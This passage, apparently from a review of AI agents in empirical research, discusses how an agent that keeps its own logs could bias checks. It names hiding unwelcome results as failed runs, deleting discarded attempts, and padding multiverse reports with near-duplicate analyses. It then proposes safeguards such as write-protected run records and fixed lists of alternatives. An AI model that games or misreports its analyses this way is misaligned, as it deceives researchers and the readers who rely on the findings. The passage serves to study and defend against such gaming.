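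### Records and alternatives that the agent supplies

An agent can bias these checks if it writes the records they depend on. In Shin's experiment, the agent kept the log and, as instructed, removed each unsuccessful version from the working history. The published archive contains the logs and the final code but not the full history, so an outsider cannot recompute every discarded attempt. POPPER leaves out tests that its agent could not complete, so an agent could exclude an unwelcome result by labelling it a failed run, and the calculation would not reveal this. Huang and colleagues saw no sign of p-hacking in the 128 failed runs. In DeepRewind, contrary evidence can trigger a rollback only if the system has recorded it in the graph as a contradiction.

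It is safer for the software that executes the agent's code to record every run automatically, in a place the agent cannot write to. This record would show what the agent tried, but not the reasonable analyses it never considered.

That gap matters for multiverse reports. Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored fewer forks than human teams and never tried some estimation methods that people had used. An agent could also pad the set of analyses with minor variations on a single analysis, which would distort the report just as it distorts the m-value.

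*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which reanalyses 324 papers, guards against choosing alternative specifications by their results. An agent fixes the list of alternatives before any agent estimates one. The agents that prepare the data may not test the treatment's effect on any outcome, and no agent checks its own work. These rules cannot remove blind spots that the agents share, and the agents all run on two models from the same company. Adding specifications from human analysts and from other companies' models would make the set less dependent on what one family of models tends to try.
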